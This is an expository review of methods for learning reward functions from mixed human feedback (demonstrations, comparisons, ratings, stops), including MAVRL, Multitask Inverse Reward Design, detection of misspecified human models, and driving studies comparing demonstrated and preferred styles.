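Early trials in HalfCheetah suggest that the choice of feedback types to average matters. Corrections were the weakest type, and every pair without them did better than either of its two types alone. However, the researchers knew which type was weakest because they could measure the true reward. Metz and colleagues call the combined model an initial version on their project page.

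### Accurate reward models and good policies

Giving more weight to the most accurate reward model may not solve the weighting problem. Metz and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between learned and true rewards on clips the models had not seen. They found only a weak link between this correlation and the performance of the policies trained on each model.

With the four-legged Ant robot, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but the trained agents performed much worse than the expert. With the Humanoid robot, the correlations were lower, but some agents performed nearly as well as the expert, particularly those trained on demonstrations.

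A test on held-out clips is a poor guide to how much weight to give each model. Very different reward functions can have the same best policy, and an agent in training may find behaviour that the model overrates but that is missing from the fixed set of clips.

### How MAVRL builds a shared posterior

Baur and colleagues instead learn one belief about the reward from all the feedback at once. They call their method multi-feedback amortized variational reward learning (MAVRL).

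Its central part is a neural network called the *reward encoder*. For each state s and action a, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a bell curve of possible rewards. A large σ indicates that the feedback provides little evidence about that part of the environment. In each training step, the method draws a reward from the curve:

r = μ + σ · ε

where ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

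A second network estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then behaving as well as possible. The method calculates the probability of each piece of feedback from the sampled rewards and the Q-values.

For comparisons, it adds up the sampled rewards along each trajectory and applies the Bradley-Terry model.

For demonstrations, it treats each step as a separate Boltzmann choice among the available actions:

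P(demonstration) = Π exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

The product runs over the steps and the sum over the actions b. This avoids a sum over every possible trajectory.

For ratings, the probability of grade k depends on the thresholds ψ on either side of it:

P(k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R)

R is the trajectory's return and F(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If the return is 1.5 and the grade's thresholds are 1 and 2, the person gives that grade 24% of the time.

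For stops, the method first measures each mistake Δ as the gap between the best available Q-value and the Q-value of the action taken. The chance that the person stops the agent at step τ, if they have not done so already, is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · Σ ρ^(τ−t) · Δₜ)

The sum runs over the steps t up to τ. A larger λ describes a stricter person, and a smaller ρ describes one who forgets earlier mistakes sooner. Suppose λ and ρ are both 0.5 and the agent makes two one-point mistakes in a row. The person has a 39% chance of stopping it after the first mistake and, if they let that one pass, a 53% chance of stopping it after the second. If nobody stops the agent, the learner uses the probability that the person would let the whole clip run.

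Training maximises a single objective:

Σ (average log-likelihood of each feedback type) − λ_KL · (distance from the prior) + λ_TD · (agreement between the two networks)

The distance is a KL divergence, and it keeps the encoder from becoming confident without evidence. The last term rewards the networks for satisfying

r(s, a) ≈ Q(s, a) − γ · Q(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action in the data. Demonstrations and stops affect only the Q-values directly, so without this term they would not influence the learned reward.

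The agreement term uses the action that the agent took next, and on the small grids most clips came from a random policy. This pulls the Q-values towards the value of behaving randomly, but the likelihoods for demonstrations and stops assume the value of behaving optimally.

### The settings that remain

Baur and colleagues say a main advantage of their method is that it needs no hand-set weights between feedback types. The noise settings (β for comparisons and demonstrations, the rating thresholds, and λ and ρ for stops) do part of the weighting instead. These settings are easier to justify than arbitrary weights because each describes something about the person that a designer could measure.

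The researchers also tuned λ_KL, λ_TD, the encoder size, the learning rate and the batch size for each environment and combination of feedback types. On LunarLander, they also tuned the policy's training settings. They report that performance was stable over a broad range of λ_KL and λ_TD. In the standard derivation of this kind of objective, λ_KL is 1, so tuning it to another value does not give the usual approximation to the posterior.

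The objective as written also weights the feedback in a less obvious way, by averaging the log-likelihoods within each feedback type, whereas Bayes' rule adds them up over all the observations. In the earlier example, the owner demonstrates X once and chooses Z over X in 20 comparisons. With every β at 1, the demonstration adds 2 to the log-odds of A over B, and each comparison subtracts 2.

| Rule | Log-odds of A over B | Belief in A |
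|---|---|---|
| Add all the observations | 2 − 40 = −38 | Almost 0% |
| Average within each type | 2 − 2 = 0 | 50% |

Multiplying each average by the number of observations would restore Bayes' rule. The search for good settings in one experiment included an option for importance weighting, which may serve this purpose.

### MAVRL against averaging and single types

Baur and colleagues compared MAVRL with an average of separately trained reward models. On the three small grids, which contained hazards or few rewards, the learner received the same mix of feedback as in the tests of a wrong β, with only one demonstration. On LunarLander, it received 32 demonstrations and 256 examples of every other feedback type. Each score is the mean of ten runs, on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward.

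| Environment | Averaged models | MAVRL, all four types |
|---|---|---|
| grid_sparse | 94.1 | 100 |
| grid_cliff | 54.9 | 100 |
| grid_trap | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| LunarLander | 59.9 | 93.5 |

MAVRL also matched or beat a slower method that samples from the posterior directly. On the grids, MAVRL trained a reward model in about 5 seconds, while the sampling method took about 155 seconds.

Maps of the learned rewards on a 10-by-10 grid suggest why the combination worked. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's path but left most of the grid uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes assigned high rewards to squares that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal, and stops marked the places to avoid.

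However, a shared posterior doesn't always beat the best single feedback type. With demonstrations alone, MAVRL scored 115.7 on LunarLander, more than the policy trained on the true reward. Adding 768 comparisons, ratings and stops lowered the score to 93.5. This contradicts Baur and colleagues' statement, in a summary for general readers, that combining types reliably beat any single type. With correct likelihoods and exact inference, extra feedback should help on average, so the drop probably comes from the approximations or from how the objective balances the types.

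The researchers also measured how far the learned rewards were from the true reward on the grids, ignoring differences due to scale, constant shifts and potential shaping. As in Metz and colleagues' study, the most accurate reward did not always produce the best policy. On grid_sparse, the combination of feedback types with the smallest distance (0.380) scored 82.3, while all four types together scored 100 with a distance of 0.383.

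In a further test, the researchers froze the learned rewards, changed the environment and trained new policies. On the grids, they replaced a growing share of the agent's actions with random ones. Policies trained on rewards learned from all four feedback types lost performance more slowly than those trained on rewards learned from a single type. On LunarLander, they increased gravity and wind. Policies trained on either the combined reward or the reward from demonstrations alone lost much less performance than a policy learned by imitation.

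### The same total amount of feedback

In the main experiment, the combined learner had more feedback than any single-type learner, so its advantage could have come from quantity alone. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a test in which every learner received the same total amount of feedback, 256 pieces on LunarLander and 64 in the other five environments. They tried each type alone, every pair and all four together. For the mixtures, they used an automatic search to choose how to divide the total among the types.

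On the grids, using the whole budget on one informative type of feedback often beat a mixture, and the strongest mixtures were pairs. The choice made a large difference. On grid_cliff, for example, the 11 options scored from 17 to 99. With only 64 pieces of feedback divided among four types, the learner may have too little of each.

Mixtures did better in the three control tasks, consistently matching or beating the best single feedback type, according to the researchers. On LunarLander, though, no option scored above the 115.7 that demonstrations alone reached in the main experiment.

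For each option, the search compared up to 200 settings and picked the one with the highest true return. This was fair to all options, but a designer with a real user can't measure true return and would have to choose the division some other way.

### Corrupted feedback

The benefit of mixing feedback types is clearer when one of them is unreliable. Baur and colleagues' tests of a wrong β for comparisons and demonstrations were part of a larger experiment on all four types. For the other two, they added noise to the returns behind the ratings and simulated a person who stopped the agent much less readily than the learner assumed.

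| Corrupted feedback | grid_cliff | grid_sparse | grid_trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, ratings or stops | at least 90% | at least 90% | at least 96% |
| Demonstrations | 38% | 50% | 77% |
| All four types | 43% | 50% | 56% |

The table shows how much of its normal performance the combined learner kept when one type of feedback was corrupted. On grid_cliff and grid_sparse, learners that used only one type kept between 10% and 79% when that type was corrupted. The other types therefore compensated well for bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for a bad demonstration.

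The way the objective weights the feedback types may contribute to this weakness. If it averages within each type, the single demonstration on a grid counts as much as all 64 comparisons together, so a wrong model of how people demonstrate can distort the whole result.

The researchers conclude that demonstrations limit the combined learner and that errors in the other feedback types don't add to the damage. The results on grid_cliff and grid_sparse fit that conclusion, but on grid_trap, corrupting all four types did more harm than corrupting the demonstration alone.

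### Evidence from real people

Metz et al. and Baur et al. both simulated all the human feedback. In the MAVRL experiments, the simulated person followed the same kinds of choice model that the learner assumed. The corruption test changed only how noisy or lenient that person was, but real people can depart from the models in other ways.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* compares human ratings with simulated ones. Eight people rated the behaviour of two simulated robots. They often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, which a simulated rater would not do. Even so, reward models trained on their ratings led to only slightly worse policies than models trained on simulated ratings.

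Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers from real people. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on a five-point scale, then chose the better one and said how much better it was. Three to five people judged most pairs. Their raw preferences agreed only moderately, so the researchers dropped outlying judgements and pairs without a clear winner, leaving 7,118 pairs.

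The strength of a preference between two answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in their ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Early experiments that converted the ratings into comparisons produced relatively poor reward models, which supports keeping each type of feedback in its own form.

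The researchers then trained reward models with 70 billion parameters and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 93.0% |
| Comparisons only, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then unweighted comparisons | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7% |

Adding comparisons to the rating model helped only when the loss accounted for the strength of each preference, and the gain was 0.7 percentage points. The combined model learned from more annotations than the models trained on only ratings or only comparisons, so some of this gain may come from the extra data.

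This method trains on one type of feedback after the other, so it doesn't show whether a weighted sum, an average or a shared posterior would work best with the same human feedback. In a study with 15 people, Mehta and Losey trained on a sum of losses for demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, but only after converting all three into pairs.

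## When feedback sources contradict each other because a human model is wrong

A shared posterior is reliable only if the learner has the right model of how people produce each type of feedback. If one of those models is wrong, the learner can treat two types of feedback as strong evidence for different reward functions, even though the person has only one.

### Noise and bias

*Noise* is error that varies from one piece of feedback to the next, so it averages out with more data. If the error pushes every piece in the same direction, it is *bias*, and more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

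Suppose the delivery robot's reward includes a weight w for distance from people, and the owner's true weight is 6. The owner steers with a remote control that loses its signal outside the square, so every demonstration stays among people. A learner that doesn't know about the signal loss estimates w as 0. If a single demonstration gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 1 after four demonstrations and 0.1 after 400, but the estimate stays at 0. The true weight is therefore 6 standard errors from the estimate after four demonstrations and 60 after 400.

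Assuming the wrong choice set has the same effect. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper buys flashy peanuts without noticing the cheaper packet, and each further purchase would make the robot more confident that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that draws the same distinction. The learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates. If the learner's model of the expert is right, the bound on its loss shrinks roughly as 1/n over n rounds. If the model is wrong, the bound gains a term proportional to the expert's suboptimality, which extra demonstrations do not remove.

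### How multiplication hides a conflict

Two sources *conflict* when their posteriors are narrow and barely overlap. Suppose the demonstrations put w at 0 and the owner's comparisons put it at 6, each with a variance of 1. The bell curves share only 0.3% of their area. With variances of 9, they would share 32%, and noise could easily explain the gap.

Multiplying the two curves gives

exp(−w² / 2) · exp(−(w − 6)² / 2) = exp(−9) · exp(−(w − 3)²)

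The last factor is a bell curve with mean 3 and variance 0.5. The demonstrations alone implied a 0.1% chance that w is above 3, and the comparisons alone implied a 0.1% chance that it is below 3. The combined belief nevertheless gives a 95% probability that w lies between 1.6 and 4.4, and it is narrower than the belief from either source alone.

Only the factor exp(−9), about 0.0001, reflects the conflict, and it cancels when the learner rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If both sources had put w at 3, the posterior would have been exactly the same.

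An answer of 3 makes sense if both sources have ordinary noise. But if one source is right and the other is biased, 3 is wrong regardless of which one is right.

### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, studied what a learner should believe in this situation. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A learner confidently infers different reward functions depending on whether it relies on her words or her choices.

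Their method takes two such reward functions as input, each a weighted sum of features, and produces a broader distribution. The robot has to act on that distribution while it can still learn more, so it should do useful work without ruling out what Alice may turn out to want. The paper proposes four requirements:

1. **Mixed weights.** The distribution should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other. If errors affect features independently, the truth may combine one source's weight for cake with the other's weight for toast.
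2. **Intermediate trade-offs.** Suppose Alice asks for the shortest flight but has usually booked the cheapest. The options are 9 hours for $1, 5 hours for $2, 2 hours for $6 and 1 hour for $9. The distribution should include reward functions that favour the two middle flights.
3. **Agreement.** Where both input rewards lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should lead to it too.
4. **Balance.** The behaviours that the two inputs favour should come up about equally often.

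The table shows how simple methods compare with Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) and its variant MIRD-IF.

| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Agreement | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two rewards | No | No | Partial | No |
| Bell curve around their average | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Random averages of the two | No | No | Partial | Roughly |
| Random averages of all mixed-weight rewards | Yes | Yes | Weak | Roughly |
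| One mixed-weight reward at random | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |
| MIRD | No | No | Full | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |

Full agreement applies to each feature separately. Partial agreement requires the two inputs to produce the same behaviour on every feature, and weak agreement also requires this of all the mixed-weight rewards.

Adding the rewards fails because it produces a single reward function with no uncertainty. The bell-curve method applies the two-source calculation above to many weights at once. It passes the first two tests only because a bell curve never reaches zero. In the example, it leaves a 0.02% chance that w is below 0.5.

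Averaging two rewards can also lose an outcome that the best plans under each have in common. Suppose the best plan for cake and the best plan for toast both leave the kitchen clean. The plan that scores highest on the average of the two rewards may make some of each and leave a mess.

MIRD avoids this by mixing behaviours instead of weights. To draw one reward function from its distribution, it does the following:

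1. It picks a random fraction b between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of trajectories. Each comes from an agent that follows the first input reward with probability b and the second otherwise.
3. It runs inverse reinforcement learning on the whole set, as if one person had produced it, and keeps the reward function it finds.

The resulting reward function produces behaviour whose average feature totals are a weighted average of those of the two input agents. True return is a weighted sum of the same totals, so it also lies between the two agents' true returns. If following one input would earn a true return of 10 and following the other would earn 2, following any reward function from MIRD earns at least 2. That is the best possible guarantee of this kind, but the guaranteed return is still low if both inputs are bad.

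MIRD-IF changes only the second step, where it draws the simulated agents' rewards from all the mixed-weight combinations. The number of combinations doubles with each feature on which the sources differ, so ten such features give 1,024.

### Caution against usefulness

The researchers tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen. An agent can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or toast, but can't undo any of these steps. It scores each action a by

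Q(a) − λ · average over r of max(Q_r(do nothing) − Q_r(a), 0)

Here Q is the expected return, and r ranges over reward functions from the combined distribution. The second term penalises actions that destroy the chance to earn reward under some r.

In one test, the first source gave cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the second gave toast 3 and cake 0, and both gave pasta 1. If both weights of 3 are mistakes, Alice wants pasta, and the agent should leave the flour unused. MIRD-IF did this, but MIRD made dough because neither input reward would ever lead to pasta.

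But making dough is the right choice if the robot should trust what the sources agree on, since both imply that Alice wants something made from dough. No method can satisfy both views, because the inputs are identical whether or not that agreement should be trusted. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend MIRD when the robot has to act on the distribution, and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the distribution contains the true reward.

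The bell curve made the agent too cautious when the sources agreed. One source gave cake a weight of 1 and the other about 0.1, so both favoured baking. The combined belief had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a 22% chance that Alice disliked cake, so the agent didn't bake. The curve's width depends only on the assumed noise, so it is too narrow when sources conflict and too wide when they agree.

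In a final test, one source rewarded only toast and the other rewarded only cake, with a smaller weight. The agent should make dough and then wait. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let the toast reward overwhelm the cake reward, though they sometimes made the agent do nothing.

These results come from one tiny environment with known rules and five runs per setting. Each draw from MIRD also requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning, which could take too much computation to be practical in a realistic task.

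### Other responses to the two-source example

The table applies several other responses to the demonstrations that put w at 0 and the comparisons that put it at 6.

| Response | Resulting belief about w |
|---|---|
| Multiply the likelihoods | 3, variance 0.5 |
| Give the demonstrations a tenth of their weight | 5.5, variance 0.9 |
| Give both sources a tenth of their weight | 3, variance 5 |
| Allow either source to be wrong | 47% near 0, 47% near 6 |
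| Correct for a known bias in the demonstrations | 5.8, variance 0.8 |
| Allow either to be wrong, then ask one question | 7% near 0, 88% near 6 |

**Lowering a weight** works if the designer knows which source is biased. If the comparisons were the biased source and w were really 0, the estimate in the second row would be almost six standard deviations from the truth. Lowering both weights makes the belief wide enough to include 0 and 6, but the best guess is still 3. Other evidence is not always enough to correct the error. In the corruption test by Baur and colleagues, the other feedback types made up for bad comparisons but not for a bad demonstration.

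Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, discount demonstrations only on the features that people neglected. Someone guiding a robot arm that is carrying a mug of coffee may keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to a person nearby. The method uses the variance in the demonstrations to detect neglected features, and a language model to identify irrelevant ones. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the laptop, flattens the belief about the person, and sets irrelevant weights near zero. Comparisons then determine the neglected weights. In the numerical example, the method would discard the demonstrations' estimate of 0, leaving 6 with variance 1, but would still use the demonstrations for every other weight.

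In simulations, this method recovered 13.0% more reward than the standard one after five comparisons, and 30.8% more in the best case. When it wrongly diagnosed a feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and performed worse at first. In a study with 12 people, the adjusted belief significantly improved the learned reward, and so did telling people which feature to watch. But the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis, so the study didn't test how well the method finds neglected features.

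**A mixture** lets the learner consider that either source may be wrong:

P(w | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(w) · Π [(1 − ε) · P(Dᵢ | w) + ε · u]

Here ε is the chance that a source is unreliable, and u is the probability density of an estimate from an unreliable source. With ε = 0.1, a flat prior from −7 to 13 and u = 0.05, the belief about w splits into two equal peaks, and the probability that both sources are right is only 0.3%. If both sources had put w at 3, that probability would have been 96%, so the mixture gives much weight to a source being unreliable only when the sources conflict.

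If demonstrations fail 20% of the time and comparisons 5%, the peak near 6 grows to 79% and the peak near 0 shrinks to 17%. But when the two peaks are equal, their average is still 3, so a robot that plans with the average weight gains nothing from the mixture.

A richer model of the human can remove the conflict by accounting for its cause. Suppose the learner knows that the weak signal makes the demonstrations underestimate w by about 5, with a standard deviation of 2. It then corrects their estimate to 5 with a variance of 5, which fits the comparisons. But if the size of the bias is completely unknown, the corrected demonstrations provide almost no information about w, and the learner's estimate depends on which source the designer chose to correct.

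In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann choices inferred rewards far less accurately than one with the right model of the person's irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A Boltzmann learner infers that the two rewards are similar, while a learner with the right model attributes the choice to the person's short planning horizon.

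More elaborate assumptions about people can make the learner do worse, though. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Milli and Dragan on people who choose feedback to teach the robot and people who simply do the task. A robot that wrongly assumed a person was teaching always did worse than one that wrongly assumed they weren't. Many richer models also assume that the person's behaviour is fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption to model someone who is still learning the task.

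**Asking the person** works best if the learner still considers both answers possible. Suppose the robot offers a choice between two trips whose returns differ by w − 3 points. An owner with β = 1 picks the first trip 95% of the time if w is 6 and 5% of the time if w is 0. If the owner picks the first trip, a robot whose belief had equal peaks near 0 and 6 now assigns 88% probability to values near 6. A robot that multiplied the likelihoods only moves its estimate of w from 3 to about 3.2.

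If the comparisons are the biased source, another comparison will repeat the bias, so the robot should ask a different kind of question. The system in *From Weights to Words* (2026) learns people's tastes in films from their choices, then states its three main conclusions in plain language. In one version, people confirm or remove each conclusion, and in another, they rate how much they like what it describes.

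### Detecting a conflict

A wrong human model is easiest to detect when the person makes a choice that the model ruled out. If the owner takes a road that isn't on the robot's map, for example, the assumed choice set is wrong. Freedman and colleagues say the robot should then fall back on a safe default behaviour.

A learner can also look for feedback that none of its candidate reward functions explains. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) do this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by inferring β together with the reward while keeping the overall size of the reward weights fixed. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every candidate, the robot can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input.

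Their robot arm carried cups, and its candidate reward functions covered only efficiency and distance from a table and a laptop. When a person gave a somewhat shaky demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right weights and a fairly high β. When a person flawlessly demonstrated keeping the cup away from someone's body, which no candidate could represent, the robot inferred the lowest β values, with no clear favourite among the candidates. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) uses the same test to recognise when a person wants something new, which it then adds to the robot's list of possible goals.

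This test can miss a conflict if we apply it to one feedback type at a time. Suppose the delivery robot's owner demonstrates X ten times and chooses Z over X in ten comparisons. Reward A fits the demonstrations perfectly, and reward B fits the comparisons perfectly. But if both types share one β, its best-fitting value is exactly 0 under either reward, so the owner appears to choose at random.

Giving each type its own β hides the problem again, because the learner can treat one type as noise. In this example it would be the comparisons, because ten random choices between two routes are 58 times as likely as ten among three. A therefore fits better overall because of the sizes of the choice sets, not the owner's reliability.

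A more direct check is to predict one type of feedback from another. The designer holds out some comparisons, trains one reward model on the rest and another on the demonstrations, and tests both on the held-out ones. Suppose the first model predicts 85% of them correctly. If the second scores 50%, which is chance, the demonstrations may be uninformative about those pairs, but if it scores 20%, the two types contradict each other.

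Some disagreement is normal even when the feedback type is the same. *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025) showed participants the same 25 pairs of trajectories in three interfaces, and their answers in any two interfaces matched only about 70% of the time. A designer who collects demonstrations in one interface and comparisons in another should expect some mismatch from the interfaces alone.

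The check can't show which source is wrong, and it can't detect a bias that both share. An owner who has never heard of the road round the edge of town will neither demonstrate it nor ask for it, and an owner who overestimates how crowded the square is may avoid it in both demonstrations and comparisons. If the true weight is 2 but both sources imply 6, each predicts the other perfectly, and multiplying their likelihoods makes the learner more confident in the error.

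### Which errors the theory tolerates

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* identifies which errors in a model of the demonstrator are harmless. It assumes unlimited demonstrations and covers three standard models: perfect choices, Boltzmann choices, and *maximum causal entropy*, in which a person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

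| Learner's model | What is wrong with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Only β | Ranks all policies correctly |
| Boltzmann | The pattern of mistakes, but the best actions are still the most frequent | Finds the best policies, may misrank others |
| Maximum causal entropy | Only the size of the bonus | Ranks all policies correctly |
| Perfect choices | Anything | No guarantee |
| Any of the three | The discount factor or the effects of actions | Possibly a very large error, however small the mistake |

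The paper also proves that a small change in observed behaviour can cause a large error in the learned reward under any model that varies continuously with the reward. The proof relies on cases where people are almost indifferent between all outcomes, so the problem may be rare in practice.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct a tiny bias that causes a huge error, but it has to distort behaviour at exactly the actions in the data. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

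average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2 / c) · KL(true behaviour, assumed behaviour)

where c measures how sharply the data distinguish between weights. Roughly, the condition means that once an action becomes less attractive as a weight rises, it never becomes more attractive again. A better model of the human then guarantees a lower bound on the error.

For short-sighted people, they bound the KL divergence by

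2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁) · (1 − γ₂))

The bound can be too loose to be useful, so it does not necessarily contradict the result on discount factors in the table. With five actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound equals 500.

The two papers also define error differently. Hong and colleagues measure error as the distance between reward weights and assume that only one setting of the weights fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption usually fails, and that two reward functions with similar weights can lead to very different behaviour.

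The experiments by Hong and colleagues support their optimism in simple cases. They collected moon-lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers changed the learner's model of the player from near-perfect play towards how these people played, the error in the learned reward fell steadily. The learner had to infer only one number, the position of the pad, which left little room for the ambiguity that causes the negative results.

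Both papers cover only demonstrations. Someone who misjudges gravity may still compare finished landings well, so a conflict between their demonstrations and comparisons can reveal that the model of the demonstrator is wrong.

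## The gap between what people demonstrate and what they say they prefer

Automated driving lets researchers test directly whether people want what they demonstrate. They can record how someone drives, then let the same person ride as a passenger in a car that drives the same way. If demonstrations show what people want, passengers should like the copy of their own driving best.

### Basu and colleagues' study

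In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) ran this test with 15 students. Each student first drove a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals for 15 to 20 minutes, through situations such as changing lanes behind a slow car or turning left at a light. On a later date, the students rode as passengers through six of those situations, grouped into four tasks. They experienced each task in four driving styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

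The researchers didn't tell the students that one of the styles was their own. Some people in a pilot had recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator's brakes and steering, so the researchers adjusted the controls, smoothed some of the sideways wobble out of the recordings, and changed the scenery and the order of the tasks.

The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also used measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in a turn to score how defensive each style was. On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task.

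However, most participants thought they were choosing their own style. On each task, 80–93% preferred the style they considered closest to their own driving, but 46–67% were wrong about which style that was. In defensiveness, the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style. One student, riding with a copy of their own driving, said the car left more room than they would have.

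The shift towards caution was significant on only two of the four tasks. On one of the others, several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and the average preference was more aggressive than the students' own driving. The statistical test also treated one person's ratings on different tasks as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The correlation of 0.86 does not prove that people want a car to drive like them. They gave both ratings in the same interview, so they may have decided that a style was theirs because they liked it.

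### What later driving studies found

Basu and colleagues' simulator didn't move, which may have made speed harder to judge. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used a simulator on a moving platform and found a similar preference. They secretly recorded people steering along a rural road while the car controlled its own speed, then drove them along the same road in four styles. The 32 people who completed the study gave a passive style 8.40 out of 10 for comfort and a replay of their own steering 7.06. They also trusted the passive style more. Only 18% clearly recognised the replay.

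The replay reproduced every steering error, and half of the participants had never used a driving simulator. They also rated a style that kept to the middle of the lane as more reliable than the replay. Some of them may therefore have disliked clumsy steering rather than their own driving style.

In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) let 14 people choose a driving style instead of rating a fixed set. After driving a simulator themselves, they rode in an automated car and adjusted settings such as its following distance and cornering. With their chosen settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, and stayed further from the car ahead. But everyone drove first and rode second, and some differences, such as better lane-keeping, may come from the automation itself.

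Not everyone prefers a car that drives more cautiously than they do. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) trained a model that could copy a person's driving and then make the copy more cautious or aggressive. Of the 24 people who tried these versions, more than 25% preferred the cautious one and more than 20% the aggressive one. More conscientious people tended to find the cautious version more competent than the copy, while people who described themselves as fast drivers tended to trust the aggressive version more.

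Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, found mixed results on a real German motorway. They recorded how 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drove the first half of a route, then asked them to drive the second half the way they would want an automated car to drive. On a scale where 0 is the most defensive, their average style moved from 0.38 to 0.36, which was not a significant difference.

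The employees later rode in a car that drove defensively and that the researchers presented as automated. Those who drove in a similar style rated its comfort at 2.26 on average, on a scale from −3 to 3, while those who drove more aggressively rated it at 1.83. Yet 26 of the 42 listed the defensive style among those they would want.

Vasile and colleagues take the comfort ratings as evidence that people prefer their own driving style. But the comparison is between ratings from different people, and aggressive drivers may be harder to please. In Haselberger and colleagues' study, people who scored high on a scale of angry driving tended to rate comfort lower whatever the car's style.

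Studies of overtaking also disagree. Vasile and colleagues report that people in *Should my car drive as I do?* by Griesche, Nicolay and colleagues (2016) preferred their own driving style. In *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, 35 drivers rated their own style against four typical ones after a break, which lasted three months according to Käthner (2017) in *Should My Vehicle Drive As I Do?*. Many but not all of the drivers liked their own style, though not in every situation, and the great majority liked certain typical styles. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* nonetheless describes research as converging on the benefits of copying the driver.

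Part of this disagreement may arise because people differ less in how they like to ride than in how they drive. If most passengers like a fairly cautious car, aggressive drivers will want one much more cautious than their own driving, while very cautious drivers will want one that drives as they do or even more aggressively. This doesn't explain the fast drivers in Schrum and colleagues' study, who favoured an even more aggressive car.

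### Risky choices and difficult controls

Bıyık and colleagues argue that habits and cognitive biases can make demonstrations differ from what people want. They cite a study by Basu and colleagues and *When Humans Aren't Optimal* by Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), which tested how people choose under risk.

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and lead to a different fine. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating had the higher expected reward.

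In another task, ten people worked with a robot arm to stack cups in the laboratory. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials.

No rationality coefficient can explain that result, because the Boltzmann rule gives the stable tower a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(β)), which is never above 50%. Kwon and colleagues predicted the choices much better with a model in which people perceive both probabilities and rewards in a distorted way.

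The study shows that a learner can misinterpret consistent caution. It doesn't show that people would later reject their choices, because the researchers set the rewards themselves and didn't compare people's actions with their later judgements. Someone who gives up one expected point for a guaranteed result may not be making a mistake.

Difficult controls cause a more obvious gap. The people described earlier who crashed in the moon-lander game, or struggled to steer a robot arm from a keyboard, presumably didn't want those results. But unlike the driving studies, neither study showed people replays of their own behaviour.

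### Possible causes and how to separate them

A driver might stay 20 metres behind the car in front but prefer 30 metres as a passenger. At least five causes could explain the difference, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Cause | Prediction | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | The driver can't reliably keep 30 metres even when trying | Ask for exactly 30 metres, then provide practice or better controls |
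| Habit | The driver can keep 30 metres but drifts back to 20 when distracted | Repeat the request while the driver does a second task |
| Mistaken picture of their own driving | The driver thinks the distance is already 30 metres | Show them the measurements and record whether they drive differently |
| Change of role | They still prefer 30 metres as a passenger after practice and accurate information | Compare rides with and without a working brake pedal |
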